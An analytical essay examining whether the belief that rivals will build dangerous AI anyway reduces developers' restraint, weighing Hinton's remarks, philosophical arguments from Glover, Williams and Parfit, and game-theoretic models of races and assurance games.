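# "Someone else will build it anyway": how belief in inevitability affects restraint in AI development

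## What the claim says and how it could be tested

People who build artificial intelligence (AI) that they consider dangerous often defend the work by saying that others would build it anyway. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton gave a well-known version of this defence in May 2023, just after he left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. His research on neural networks (programs that learn from examples instead of following written rules) underlies today's AI systems. He told the New York Times that a part of him now regretted his life's work, and that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have" (quoted in Fortune, 2023, and in The San Juan Daily Star's reprint of the article).

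Hinton was looking back, but the same thought matters more when someone is still deciding what to do, because it may change the decision. The claim is that a developer who believes somebody will build a system regardless feels less responsible for building it, takes less care, and goes faster.

Only a few developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI systems, because performance has so far risen with the amount of data and computing power used, and few firms control enough of both. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, attributes these firms' dominance to this link between scale and performance. Several of the developers aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work.

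Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), list the commercial reasons for wanting to be first. A leader can patent its inventions or keep them secret, make it costly for customers to switch, and get scarce hardware, data and researchers before its rivals do. The three researchers also concede that the advantage may not exist. A firm that arrives later can borrow from the leader's research and knows more about the market and the rules, and some economists have argued that these gains often outweigh the leader's. For governments, the supposed prize is larger. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is critical of the idea that the United States should race, describes it as a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead big enough to let its holder dominate everyone else. The paper argues that losing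 the race is much less frightening without that prospect.

A race, then, is a contest in which the parties think they benefit from being first and in which taking care slows them down. It doesn't need a finish line. *Against racing to AGI* does require one, and gives GDP as an example of something nobody races for, but Askell and colleagues allow for a perpetual race to stay ahead. In both kinds of race, the parties are tempted to take less care.

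Restraint means making a sacrifice by not building a capability, or by delaying it, testing it longer or limiting its release. The sacrifice is part of the definition, since a firm that holds back a product because it does not work is not restraining itself. Askell and colleagues give examples of such sacrifices. A speed limit makes a self-driving car safer but less useful. A company that refuses to build a facial recognition system because it could undermine civil liberties gives up the revenue. A company that tests for longer may lose its lead.

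### Three claims inside one belief

The inevitability belief is that someone will build a capability at about the same time whatever one does. It combines claims about whether the capability will be built, when it will be built, and how much one's own actions affect this. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for the others.

The claim about arrival is only that the capability will exist some day. It is the easiest of the three to defend, but it supports the least, because someone can accept it and still think a ten-year delay is well worth having. Not everyone accepts it. The AI Now Institute cites a survey of nearly five hundred AI researchers, published in 2025, in which 76 per cent thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up then-current methods would produce AGI. But they were judging only the methods of the time, and someone who doubts those may still expect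 another method to succeed.

The claim about timing is that the capability will exist at about the same time without me. In a December 2025 conversation reported in *Hinton Says He Feels A Bit of Regret but Not Guilt* (Sun, 2025), Hinton said that without Newton or Einstein things "would have been delayed a lot", whereas without him they might have been delayed "a week or two". So on his account, the length of the delay is a question of fact, and the answer differs from person to person. His answer may well be right for one researcher in a crowded field, but it does not carry over to a company that trains one of a handful of leading systems. The delays also can't simply be added across people. Even if the field would lose only two weeks without any one of a hundred researchers, it might hardly exist if all hundred were missing.

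The remaining claim, about influence, is that nothing I do changes what others do. Hinton relied on something like it when he told the BBC in 2023 that if everyone in the United States stopped developing AI, China would just gain a big lead, as the Finnish newspaper Helsingin Sanomat reported. This assumes that Chinese developers' plans are fixed. They may be, but it is at least as easy to imagine that they depend on what American developers do. Askell and colleagues point out that when one company visibly trusts another less, the other has reason to trust it less in return, and that greater trust can be returned in the same way. If rivals hurry partly because they see us hurrying, our own conduct helps cause the development we call inevitable. *Against racing to AGI* similarly argues that a country has no urgent need to race if the others are not planning to build AGI rapidly.

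A person or firm is pivotal if its choice decides whether the outcome happens. Someone who fully holds the inevitability belief denies being pivotal in two ways. They believe that their work is not needed for the result, and that their example will not influence anyone whose work is needed. Speakers often argue only that a technology will arrive, then assume both of these claims without supporting them.

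### Two arguments, and a motive that needs neither

People draw two different conclusions from the belief. One is the replacement argument, that my doing it makes no difference because someone else will do it if I don't. The other is the better-hands argument, that since someone will do it, it is better that a careful party does it first. The two sound alike and the same people use both, but nobody can consistently hold both about the same outcome because their factual claims conflict. The better-hands argument depends on my choice making a very important difference to who gets there first and how carefully, whereas under the replacement argument my choice changes nothing important. Whether either argument morally excuses anyone is a separate question.

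The two arguments also differ in how strongly they encourage development. The replacement argument removes a reason to stop but gives no reason to continue, let alone to hurry. Someone who believes their work makes no difference could just as well quit, and needs some other motive, such as a salary or an interesting problem, to stay. The better-hands argument does give a reason to hurry, because a careful party that comes second has failed by its own standard. Askell and colleagues note in passing that a company might even build a system it considers worse than no system at all, provided that it considers the rival's system worse still.

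The argument therefore depends heavily on the premise that it is better for one's own side to build the technology than for a rival to do so. *Against racing to AGI* distinguishes the view that a country should race out of self-interest from the view that it morally ought to race, and holds that the moral view depends on assuming that the country's victory would be much better for the world. In his remark about China, Hinton predicts who would lead if the Americans stopped, but does not explain why that would be worse.

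Ordinary competition is a separate mechanism, since a firm may hurry for profit whatever it believes about inevitability. Askell and colleagues describe how this works among companies that value first place above second and second above third. If one company spends less on safety in order to move faster, its expected place improves and the others' places worsen, which gives them a reason to cut their own safety spending. This can happen even if no company believes that the technology is coming regardless, or feels excused by that belief, as long as each thinks a rival may reach the customers first. Askell and colleagues assume that companies care only about profit as a worst case. They do not find the assumption plausible, and they warn that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling.

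In practice, the effect of the inevitability belief is hard to distinguish from that of ordinary competition, because the same news strengthens both. A firm that speeds up after hearing that a rival is close to success may be doing so because the capability now looks inevitable or because the firm now has more to lose by waiting.

### The causal claim

The claim that the belief weakens restraint and speeds up development has four links:

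1. The inevitability belief lowers the responsibility that a developer feels for the result.
2. A developer who feels less responsible shows less restraint.
3. Less restraint makes development faster.
4. Visible speed strengthens everyone's belief that the capability is coming whatever they do.

The last link leads back to the start, so if all four hold, the belief helps make itself true. Any of the links could fail.

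Hinton linked his belief in inevitability to how responsible he felt. After giving his estimate of a week or two, he added, "so I don't feel that guilty". But in the same conversation he gave other reasons for not feeling very guilty. He had expected AI to be mainly good, he had not been very aware of the risks, and many people had developed it together. His remarks therefore don't show how guilty he would feel if he thought himself irreplaceable.

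Developers who feel less responsible may not act any differently, because conscience is only one of the things that hold a company back. Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies do not race to the bottom on safety, even though they also gain from reaching the market early. They think the most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and market forces make companies pay for their failures. Where this outside pressure is strong, developers who have convinced themselves that they aren't responsible will still test their products. Askell and colleagues judged the pressure to be weaker on AI companies than on companies in other industries. If they are right, the conduct of AI companies depends more on whether developers feel responsible.

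Less restraint speeds up development only if safety work adds less to the pace than whatever else the company could have done with the money, an assumption that Askell and colleagues state openly. The assumption fails if, for example, a company skips its tests and then loses the time it saved because it has to withdraw a faulty system.

Talk of AGI, rather than faster development, may reinforce the belief that AI is inevitable. The AI Now Institute argues that such talk gives AGI a "veneer of inevitability", the idea that if one company does not achieve it another will, and that this gives governments an excuse not to act. If so, announcements and sales pitches can spread the belief well before development actually speeds up. Game theory has formal models of how this kind of expectation can make building the better choice for each side.

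The belief can also speed up development without making anyone feel less responsible. A developer persuaded by the better-hands argument may feel more responsible than before and hurry for that reason. Fear can have a similar effect. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of an AI system if lagging behind a rival seemed unacceptable to them. Those officials might still feel fully responsible for their decision. So evidence that the belief speeds up development would not by itself show that it does so by making people feel less responsible.

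### The rival explanation

The belief may have little or no effect on restraint. People may instead decide to build for money, prestige or curiosity, and adopt the belief afterwards because it justifies their choice.

Hinton's own record gives this some support. *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), a New Yorker profile of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, recounts a conversation at the Royal Society in London in which Hinton told Bostrom that he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people. Bostrom asked why he was doing the research. Hinton replied that he could give "the usual arguments", but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". He was echoing Robert Oppenheimer, who led the American effort to build the atomic bomb and who said that when you see something "technically sweet" you go ahead and do it. According to the New York Times article of 2023, *'The Godfather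 of A.I.' Leaves Google and Warns of Danger Ahead* (quoted in Hasnain, 2023), Hinton used to paraphrase Oppenheimer when people asked how he could work on something dangerous, but had since stopped. He had changed the reason he gave for the same research, and the later reason is the one he himself called an excuse.

This evidence comes from one man, though, and his recollections are not entirely consistent. In 2025 he recalled not having been very aware of the risks, yet in 2015 he had expected state terror. The 2025 remark may refer to his decision to enter the field decades earlier. In January 2026 he told the BBC, as The Indian Express reported in *'They will wipe us out'*, that AI "would have been developed without me" and that he would make the same decisions again. We would expect him to say this whether that belief had guided his decisions or only reconciled him to them.

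Money is the obvious candidate motive for the heads of today's companies. In *'We would have been better off never developing it'*, Tom's Guide reports that Hinton told The Guardian that Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Sam Altman understand the risks and would "rather have the money". He stated this as his belief and gave no evidence. The AI Now Institute argues more carefully that asserting that AGI is always on the horizon keeps investment flowing to the firms that assert it. But people can sincerely hold a belief that is profitable, so its usefulness to a company does not settle whether it influences the people who run the company.

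The two explanations can both be true. Someone may take a job for the money, later adopt the belief to ease his conscience, and then stay when he would otherwise have left. The explanations still predict different responses to good evidence that rivals would hold back. If the belief causes the haste, that evidence should slow people down. If the belief only justifies a choice they made for other reasons, they will accept the evidence and find another justification. Whether the belief is true needs separate evidence, because it could serve as an excuse or cause a race either way.

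No single kind of evidence covers all of this. Theory can show when an expectation about rivals makes haste the better choice, and whether a belief could bring about what it predicts, but not whether anyone in an AI company reasons that way. Experiments can vary what people believe about others and measure what they feel and do. They are the best available test of how belief affects responsibility and how responsibility affects restraint, although the participants are not running AI companies. They also need to vary belief in inevitability itself. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players responded to the opponent's previous move and chose the unsafe option more readily when they were behind. This result concerns competitive pressure and leaves open whether believing the outcome inevitable would have had a separate effect. History is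 better suited to testing whether the belief was true, because archives opened later can reveal whether the feared rival was building anything and how it responded when someone stopped. However, the cases are few, and nobody can rerun them without the belief. Documents record what developers said and when, so they can show whether the belief came before or after the decision. Most were written for an audience, so a company's rules can be better evidence than its speeches, especially when a safety policy contains a competitor clause, which lets the company relax or drop a safeguard because its rivals lack it.

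## Does it matter morally that someone else would do it?

Bad arguments can influence people as much as good ones, so the replacement argument could speed up AI development whether or not it is sound. To judge whether it is sound, it helps to set out its steps:

1. Someone will build the system anyway.
2. So my refusing to build it changes nothing.
3. I am responsible only for what my choice changes.
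4. So I do nothing wrong by building it.

If refusing changes nothing, and people are responsible only for what they change, the conclusion follows. Any mistake must be in the premise about responsibility or in the inference from "someone will build it" to "my refusing changes nothing."

The philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975) begins *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* with a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he doesn't. Glover adds that people defended British arms supplies to South Africa in a similar way. He points out that if this is a good defence, almost any wicked act has one, because somebody will always take the job of hired killer or chief torturer for a police force. Most of us would not take the argument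 seriously from a torturer, but Glover thinks it is very hard to refute, particularly for consequentialists, who judge acts wholly or mainly by their outcomes.

### What "anyway" leaves out

One developer's refusal to build a system can change a good deal even if someone else will build it anyway. The claim that others will build it "anyway" leaves out how likely they are to succeed, when they would succeed, and how they would go about it.

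Suppose that if one laboratory refuses to build a system, there is a 10 per cent chance that nobody builds it in the period we care about, and a 90 per cent chance that somebody builds it six months later than the laboratory would have. Refusing then creates a 10 per cent chance of not having the system in that period and an expected delay of 5.4 months (90 per cent of six months), even though most people would describe this as a case where someone will build it anyway.

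How much refusing is worth depends on the system. If the system would bring a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, a one-in-ten chance of not having it lowers the risk by half a percentage point, before we count anything useful that people do with the extra months. Very few people ever make a decision that affects as many lives as that half-point reduction would. If the system would mostly do good, the same delay is a loss, and the laboratory should not refuse. The calculation doesn't settle which kind of system it is, but on these figures the laboratory can't say that its choice makes no difference.

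The figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones well. If the laboratory withdraws, rivals might shorten the delay by hiring its staff and winning its customers, or lengthen it by relaxing once they have one less competitor. Whoever builds the system instead may test it more or less thoroughly and may sell it to different people. The replacement argument works only if all of these differences are close to zero, which is a much stronger claim than that somebody will eventually build the system.

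A defender could still argue that the difference, though real, is too small to matter. Glover treats this as a separate argument and answers it by distinguishing two kinds of outcome. An election has a sharp boundary, so my vote doesn't affect the result if my candidate wins or loses by many votes. A power cut is a matter of degree. If I run an electric heater during a shortage, I may lengthen everyone's power cut by a hundredth of a second, which nobody will notice, but many heaters together will cause a long cut. For harms of degree, Glover holds that if a hundred acts like mine together cause a noticeable harm, I have caused a hundredth of it rather than none.

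He defends this with a story about bandits. A hundred armed bandits raid a village of a hundred people, and each takes one villager's lunch. They begin to have moral doubts, so in the next raid each bandit takes a single bean from every plate. Each lunch consists of a hundred beans, so the villagers go just as hungry, but no bandit has taken a noticeable amount from any villager. Someone who counts unnoticeable harms as zero has to agree with the bandits that they did no wrong the second time.

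The pace of AI research is more like the power cut, since each researcher or company brings a capability forward, even if only by the week or two that Hinton credited to himself. On Glover's principle, each is responsible for their share. Whether anyone builds a particular system may be more like the election, where a single refusal can achieve nothing. But a voter who doesn't know the result in advance has some chance of deciding it, and Glover notes that the case for voting gets stronger as the result gets less certain. Because only a handful of companies can build the most capable systems, each is far more likely to decide the outcome than a voter in a national election.

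### Whether responsibility stops at what one changes

Suppose the facts fully support the argument, so that the replacement would start the same day, work just as fast and take just as much care. Is the person who builds the system innocent?

A strict consequentialist has to say that it does matter if the total outcome is the same either way. Glover accepts this, but argues that the outcome is rarely the same for a scientist offered weapons work, because taking the job has side effects. If he refuses, he could look for more useful research, which the other applicants might not have done. If he accepts, colleagues who respect his views may think better of weapons work. Refusing on principle lowers its standing a little, whereas an applicant who fails to get the job will complain about the shortage of posts and do nothing to discredit the research. A scientist who refuses can also campaign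 against such work without looking like a hypocrite. He could instead take the job and slow the research by doing just enough to keep his post, but he would have to deceive people every day, and Glover doubts that he could keep the dishonesty out of the rest of his life.

The philosopher Bernard Williams distrusted such appeals to side effects, observing in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973) that people demand little evidence for remote effects when those effects lead to the respectable answer. Glover concedes that side effects will not always justify refusing the job. If the scientist has a large family, no influence on his colleagues and hardly any prospect of other work, taking the weapons job may have better consequences than refusing it, and a consistent consequentialist will then tell him to take it.

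For a consequentialist, then, whether the replacement argument succeeds depends on who uses it. A junior engineer with few other prospects may be close to Glover's unlucky scientist. The excuse is weakest for the people whose decisions matter most, such as the heads of leading AI companies. They have plenty of other ways to make a living, and investors, governments and rival companies all notice what they do.

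Williams rejected the consequentialist approach itself, not just its calculations. He imagined George, a chemist with a new doctorate and poor health who cannot find work. George's wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that does research on chemical and biological warfare. George says he opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that the laboratory will carry on regardless, and that if George refuses, the job will go to another young chemist, who has no scruples and will probably pursue the research with more zeal.

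Williams thinks a utilitarian, a consequentialist who aims at the greatest total happiness, would find it obvious that George should accept. Williams disagrees. He rejects what he calls negative responsibility, the idea that if I knowingly let a worse outcome happen, I am as responsible for it as if I had brought it about. On that view, it doesn't matter whether I or somebody else causes a result. The replacement argument makes the same assumption, but the developer uses it to reduce his responsibility rather than add to it.

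Williams illustrates what this leaves out with the case of Jim, a traveller who comes upon soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers to free nineteen of them if Jim shoots one himself. If Jim refuses, a soldier, Pedro, will kill all twenty. Their deaths would then be an outcome of Jim's refusal, but Jim would not have made Pedro shoot, and the captain would be lying if he told Jim "you leave me with no alternative". Pedro acts on his own aims, as do the keener chemist and the rival AI company.

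Williams calls George's opposition to these weapons a commitment, meaning something a person takes seriously enough to build part of his life around. If George must abandon it whenever other people's plans change which action has the best consequences, then his actions no longer come from his own convictions. Williams calls this an attack on George's integrity in the most literal sense. He doesn't make protecting integrity an absolute rule, though. He thinks the utilitarian is probably right about Jim, but denies that we could find this out by asking only the utilitarian's questions.

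Glover replied that people who reason like this may be keeping their own hands clean at other people's expense. He named their view after Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that a brave man could let the lie come into the world, so long as it did not come through him. Glover argued against this view by retelling a story from *The Brothers Karamazov*, in which an old woman is being pulled out of the lake of fire by an onion, the one thing she ever gave away. When other sinners catch hold of her, she kicks them off, shouting that the onion is hers, and it breaks. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) made a related comparison between two people who relieve suffering, one out of sympathy and the other because he wants to think of himself as good. The sympathetic one seems the better person, although he gives no thought to his own virtue.

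The charge of self-indulgence is a serious objection to Jim if he refuses, because nineteen people die who could have been saved. It has little force against someone who refuses to build a system that an identical replacement would build anyway. The outcome is otherwise the same, so the refusal harms only the person who refuses and those who depend on his income. A developer who relies on the pure replacement argument therefore cannot also accuse the refuser of self-indulgence. To do that, he has to claim that the replacement would be worse, which is the better-hands argument.

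Another weakness of the appeal to integrity is that it protects whatever commitments a person happens to have. George opposes the weapons, but a researcher who has spent his life trying to build a thinking machine has a commitment too, and Williams's account of integrity gives him no reason to abandon it. The account therefore explains why objectors need not join in, but not why people without objections should stop.

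Some people believe that someone else would have done what they did and still refuse to treat that as an excuse. Andrew Fastow, the chief financial officer who helped hide the losses of the energy company Enron, said that Enron would have found another finance chief if he had objected, "but that doesn't excuse it". He compared the excuse to defending a murder by saying that somebody else would have committed it. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) quote the remark in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, an economic study of how people behave when they doubt that their choice is decisive. Fastow said this after serving a prison sentence, so it is weak evidence of how he reasoned at Enron, but his comparison is fair.

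A murder with two killers shows why the premise that people are responsible only for what their own choice changes is false as it stands. Suppose that two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and that either bullet would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. On that premise, neither gunman did wrong, yet together they killed someone. In the third chapter of his book, Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together do harm, even if the act alone makes no difference. To avoid blaming bystanders, he limits the group to the smallest set of people who would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently.

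On this view, the AI developers who could together have prevented a dangerous system share responsibility for it, even if none of them could have prevented it alone. The best reply is that this helps us assign blame but not decide what to do. A developer who is certain that the others will continue may agree that the group is acting wrongly and still ask what withdrawing would achieve. That is a fair question about the benefits of refusing. But the replacement argument was supposed to show that building is innocent, and hardly anyone would accept the same defense from a gunman who fired because he was certain that another shooter's bullet would kill the victim anyway.

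### When every developer makes the argument

Suppose only three companies can build a certain system. Each says, correctly, that the other two will build it anyway, but all three are going ahead only because they accept this argument. If all three rejected it, the premise that someone will build the system anyway would be false.

Each company's premise is about its rivals, so no single company is reasoning in a circle. But the three together are, because their only reason for calling the system inevitable is that each of them believes it is. The argument therefore cannot justify what they are doing as a group, even if each company is right about the other two.

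Parfit gives an example of how people can go wrong together without any of them making an individual mistake. Two people each choose among three acts. If both choose the first, either would have made things worse by choosing differently on his own, yet they have reached only the third-best result. They would have done better if both had chosen the second act, and better still if one had chosen the second and the other the third. Parfit concludes that consequentialism fails to direct people towards the best results, not that it directs them away from those results. Three consequentialist AI companies could be in the same position, each correct about what to do given what the others are doing.

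Glover doubts that we can answer the "someone else would do it" argument by asking what would happen if everyone did the same. He draws on the philosopher David Lyons, who argued that the description of an act must include every relevant circumstance. The question then becomes what would happen if every qualified scientist took a weapons job in cases where an equally qualified scientist would take it if the first refused. The answer is still that it would make no difference. Leaving out what others will do changes the answer, but acting on that answer may be disastrous. Glover's example is a state in a balance of terror that disarms because it would be best if every state did, and is destroyed because no other state follows.

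This is also the best reply to the charge of circularity. A premise that is true only because others have accepted a bad argument is still true, and a company that ignores it may disappear without achieving anything. But the reply assumes that the others' plans are fixed, and Glover's account of what he calls spirals gives a reason to doubt this. When fewer people buy a currency, confidence in it falls, and still fewer people buy it. A small political party that gains votes starts to look as if it could win, and so gains more. AI developers who watch one another could start a spiral of this kind in either direction. Glover admits that we usually can't tell where a spiral begins or how fast it will move. Even so, a company that has never tried to find out how its rivals would respond isn't justified in assuming that their plans are fixed.

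Pressing on may also be unfair to developers who are already holding back. Glover thinks someone who stops helping to push a car uphill is unfair to the others, who have to push harder, whereas someone who doesn't vote makes no extra work for other voters. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of lecture notes on his essay, objects that unfairness may be wrong whether or not it burdens anyone. We can leave that dispute aside for AI companies, because one that presses on while others wait does burden them. It is more like the person who stops pushing the car, since it can take the others' customers and researchers, which makes it harder for them to keep waiting.

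Glover also considers the objection that consequentialist reasoning would have terrible results if it became popular, because most people are not subtle thinkers and tend to favour themselves. He answers in part that a consequentialist can consistently keep some of his reasoning secret. Developers who make the replacement argument in public cannot give that answer. If their rivals believe them, those rivals will have more reason to think that the system will be built anyway.

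### The better-hands argument

The older chemist made the offer partly to help George and his family. He also made the better-hands argument, admitting in confidence that the other candidate's zeal alarmed him and that he preferred to see George in the job.

Boris Johnson, then the British foreign secretary, used the replacement argument in the House of Commons in October 2016, during a debate on a motion to suspend arms sales to Saudi Arabia. The motion followed allegations that exported weapons were being used for war crimes in Yemen. Johnson answered that Britain would be "vacating a space" which other Western countries would rapidly fill, and that they would supply arms with "nothing like the same compunctions or criteria or respect for humanitarian law". Falk and colleagues, who quote the speech, call this a refined version of the argument because Johnson claimed that British involvement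 had good side effects. They add that such claims may often be mere excuses. AI companies make much the same argument about less careful rivals.

The argument can be a good one, but only if there is a real difference in care and that difference affects what happens. Johnson spoke of compunctions, but a British official's compunctions help people in Yemen only if they change which weapons are sold or how the buyer uses them. If the allegations were true, the British criteria had not been enough to prevent the crimes, and Johnson would have had to show that another supplier's criteria would have permitted worse crimes.

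The better-hands argument also works only if the careful party does not speed things up. There is one job in George's laboratory, so if he takes it he keeps the zealous chemist out, and the research goes more slowly. Glover's reluctant scientist also planned to do good by working slowly. A British arms sale may likewise take the place of a French or American one. But a careful AI company does not take the place of a careless one. The careless company carries on with an additional competitor, and the careful company usually has to do good by moving fast enough to finish first.

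A careful company can raise the risk of disaster by joining a race, as some invented figures show. Suppose a careless company working alone would bring a 20 per cent risk, and a careful one 10 per cent. If the careful company joins in and has an even chance of finishing first, the average risk falls to 15 per cent. But if competition makes both companies hurry, and this adds six percentage points to the risk whichever of them wins, the average is 21 per cent, which is higher than if the careful company had stayed out. On these figures, joining in helps only if the hurry adds less than five points.

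The 10 per cent figure also depends on the careful company testing as thoroughly when a rival is about to overtake it as it did when it was comfortably ahead. If it gradually cuts its testing to match the careless company's, the benefit disappears but the hurry remains. This condition is the hardest to check beforehand, because a company may sincerely intend to be careful without knowing what it will do under pressure.

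All three conditions could be met if a single reckless rival were almost certain to succeed, and a careful company were far enough ahead to spend months on testing and still finish first. The rival would also have to be working as fast as it could already, so that the careful company's presence did not hurry it. If the careful company then withdrew, it would leave other people to bear a serious risk in order to keep out of the work itself. Its position would be much like Jim's if he refused to shoot, and even Williams thought that Jim should probably do it. The charge of self-indulgence would be fair, and building the system could be right.

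But Jim could see the captives, and he had been told exactly what would happen if he refused. The company has to estimate how reckless its rival is, how large its lead is and how careful it will remain, and it has a financial interest in all three answers. If it claims that its choice makes the outcome better, it cannot later drop its safeguards and excuse itself by saying that someone else would have built the system anyway.

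## When does expecting a rival to build make building the better choice?

A developer that takes full responsibility for what it builds may still build because it expects a rival to. Whether this is a good reason depends on how much the developer values each outcome. A simple way to work this out is to use game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

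Suppose that two developers must each decide whether to build a dangerous system or hold back, and that neither knows what the other will do. Each developer faces four possible outcomes, with these values:

- H if both hold back
- W if it builds alone
- L if only the rival builds
- R if both build

The values cover everything the developer cares about, which may include strangers' safety as well as profit, so the developer in the model need not be selfish.

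Let p be the developer's estimate of the probability that the rival builds. On average, holding back is worth (1 − p)H + pL and building is worth (1 − p)W + pR. If the rival holds back, the developer loses H − W by building. If the rival builds, the developer gains R − L by building. When both differences are positive, the two choices are equally good at the threshold

p* = (H − W) / ((H − W) + (R − L))

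The developer should hold back when p is below p* and build when p is above it.

### The same belief in four games

The threshold exists only for some payoffs. The invented numbers below change W and R while keeping H at 10 and L at 0.

| Game | W | R | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance game | 8 | 3 | Hold if p is below 0.4, build if it is above |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 12 | 3 | Build at every p |
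| Shared disaster | 8 | −2 | Hold at every p |
| Chicken | 12 | −2 | Build if p is below 0.5, hold if it is above |

In the assurance game, each side prefers to hold back if the other does. The developer's payoff from building is 2 lower than from holding back if the rival holds back, and 3 higher if the rival builds. Building is therefore the better choice when the chance of the rival building is above 2/(2 + 3), or 40 per cent. A developer that puts that chance at 30 per cent should hold back, and one that puts it at 50 per cent should build. Two developers with identical values can make opposite choices only because they disagree about how likely the rival is to build.

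If W rises to 12, perhaps because a sole owner of the system would gain great power, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Building gains the developer 2 if the rival holds back and 3 if the rival builds, so it is the better choice whatever the rival does. Yet both sides would prefer the 10 each they would get by holding back to the 3 each they get when both build. A developer in this position may say that it builds because its rival will, but it would build even if it were sure that the rival would not.

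In the shared disaster, W is 8 again but R falls to −2, because the two developers rush each other into an accident that is worse than losing. Holding back is now better by 2 at every p, even when the rival is certain to build.

Chicken takes its name from a dare in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses face. With W at 12 and R at −2, building gets the developer 2 more than holding back if the rival holds back, and 2 less if the rival builds. The more certain the developer is that the rival will build, the stronger its reason to hold back. Each side therefore has a motive to exaggerate its determination to build, because if a developer convinces its rival that nothing will stop it, the rival does best to hold back and the developer gets 12. A company in a game of chicken might announce that its system is inevitable without believing it. In an assurance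 game the same announcement would backfire, because it would give the rival a reason to build.

So the assurance game is the only one in which believing that a rival will build pushes a developer towards building. Anyone who gives this belief as their reason for building must also accept that they would rather hold back if the rival did, and that joining the rival is better than losing to it.

### When holding back changes what the rival does

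So far p has stayed the same whatever the developer does. Suppose that in the assurance game the developer puts p at 0.6. Building is worth 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 3 = 5 and holding back is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4, so it builds. But if the rival is watching, and would be only 30 per cent likely to build after seeing the developer hold back, then holding back is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. Building was therefore a mistake, even though the estimate of 0.6 was correct for a world in which the developer builds.

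People who believe the rival will build anyway make this mistake when the rival is in fact responsive, because they treat p as fixed. Even a modest response can matter. In this example, holding back is better than building if it lowers p from 0.6 to below 0.5.

Even in the prisoner's dilemma, holding back can be the better choice if it makes the rival less likely to build. With p at 0.6, building is worth 6.6, and holding back is worth more if it lowers p below 0.34. The usual advice to build regardless of what the rival does assumes that the two choices are independent, as they would be if each side made a single decision in secret. AI companies make many decisions over several years and can see much of what the others are doing.

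Restraint can also encourage a rival to build. In a game of chicken, a rival that sees the developer hold back does best to build. The same is true in a prisoner's dilemma, unless the rival expects to suffer for it later. A developer has most reason to expect a rival to follow its example if the rival is in an assurance game, so the developer needs to know the rival's payoffs as well as its own.

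*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example in which the decision to build can depend on treating p as fixed. The United States is close to building superintelligence, a system far beyond people at almost every intellectual task. It thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of the system, and that there is a 20 per cent chance (p) that China will build superintelligence if the United States does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds, despite risking human extinction. But if American restraint, together with an agreement that both sides could verify, brought p below 10 per cent, the same comparison would favour holding back.

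### A belief that makes itself true

Game theorists call a pair of choices an equilibrium if neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. The prisoner's dilemma has one equilibrium, in which both sides build. The assurance game has a second, in which both hold back. If each side in the assurance game is sure that the other will build, both build and get 3 each, but if each is sure that the other will hold back, both hold back and get 10 each. In either case, both sides' expectations turn out to be correct.

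This makes the inevitability belief hard to test by watching rivals. A developer that expects a race, builds, and then sees its rival build will feel that events have confirmed its view. But it has learned only that the rival would build in those circumstances, not what the rival would have done if it had expected restraint. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, compare this with a bank run, in which a depositor who does not need his money still withdraws it if he thinks others are about to withdraw theirs.

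Baliga and Sjöström show that a small doubt about the other side's motives can be enough to make both sides build, even if both prefer the equilibrium in which they hold back. In their model, two governments decide whether to acquire new weapons. A government that stays unarmed while the other arms suffers a loss, d. A government that arms incurs a cost, c, which may include moral and political reluctance as well as money. If it is the only one to arm, it also receives a small gain, μ. If neither arms, both get zero. In the notation above, H is 0, W is μ − c, L is −d and R is −c, so the threshold is (c − μ)/(d − μ). Each government knows its own cost but not the other's.

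A government whose cost is lower than μ will arm whatever it expects the other to do, and we can call it a determined racer. Suppose that d is 10, μ is 0.4, and costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 8. Five per cent of possible governments are then determined racers, so any government faces at least a 5 per cent chance that the other will arm. That is enough to make every government with a cost below 0.88 arm, which brings the share that will arm to 11 per cent. Governments that work this out now see at least an 11 per cent chance, so more of them decide to arm. The share rises to 18 per cent, then 27, 37, 50, 65 and 82, until every government has decided to arm before any has acquired a weapon.

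Baliga and Sjöström prove that the doubt spreads to everyone, however rare the determined racers are, if there are enough governments at each level of reluctance to pass it on. The exact requirement, which they call the multiplier condition, is that for every cost c, the share of possible governments with a cost of c or less must be at least c/d. Suppose instead that 5 per cent of governments are determined racers but all the others have costs between 4 and 8. Even the least reluctant of these others would arm only if it put the chance of the other side arming at 37.5 per cent or more, so a 5 per cent chance is too low to make any of them arm. Restraint is then an equilibrium again, but so is a race, because everyone still arms if everyone expects it.

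If AI developers are in a similar position, one reckless company can frighten even the most cautious companies indirectly. It worries the company that is already nearly willing to race, which then worries the next. In the model, the doubt cannot spread if determined racers are rare enough and both sides know one side's true preferences.

Baliga and Sjöström find an equilibrium in which declaring one's preferences works, even though every government has a reason to sound peaceful. Promises are easy to make, and each government wants the other to stay unarmed, whatever it plans to do itself. In this equilibrium, each side first announces that it is a dove or a hawk, and then decides whether to arm.

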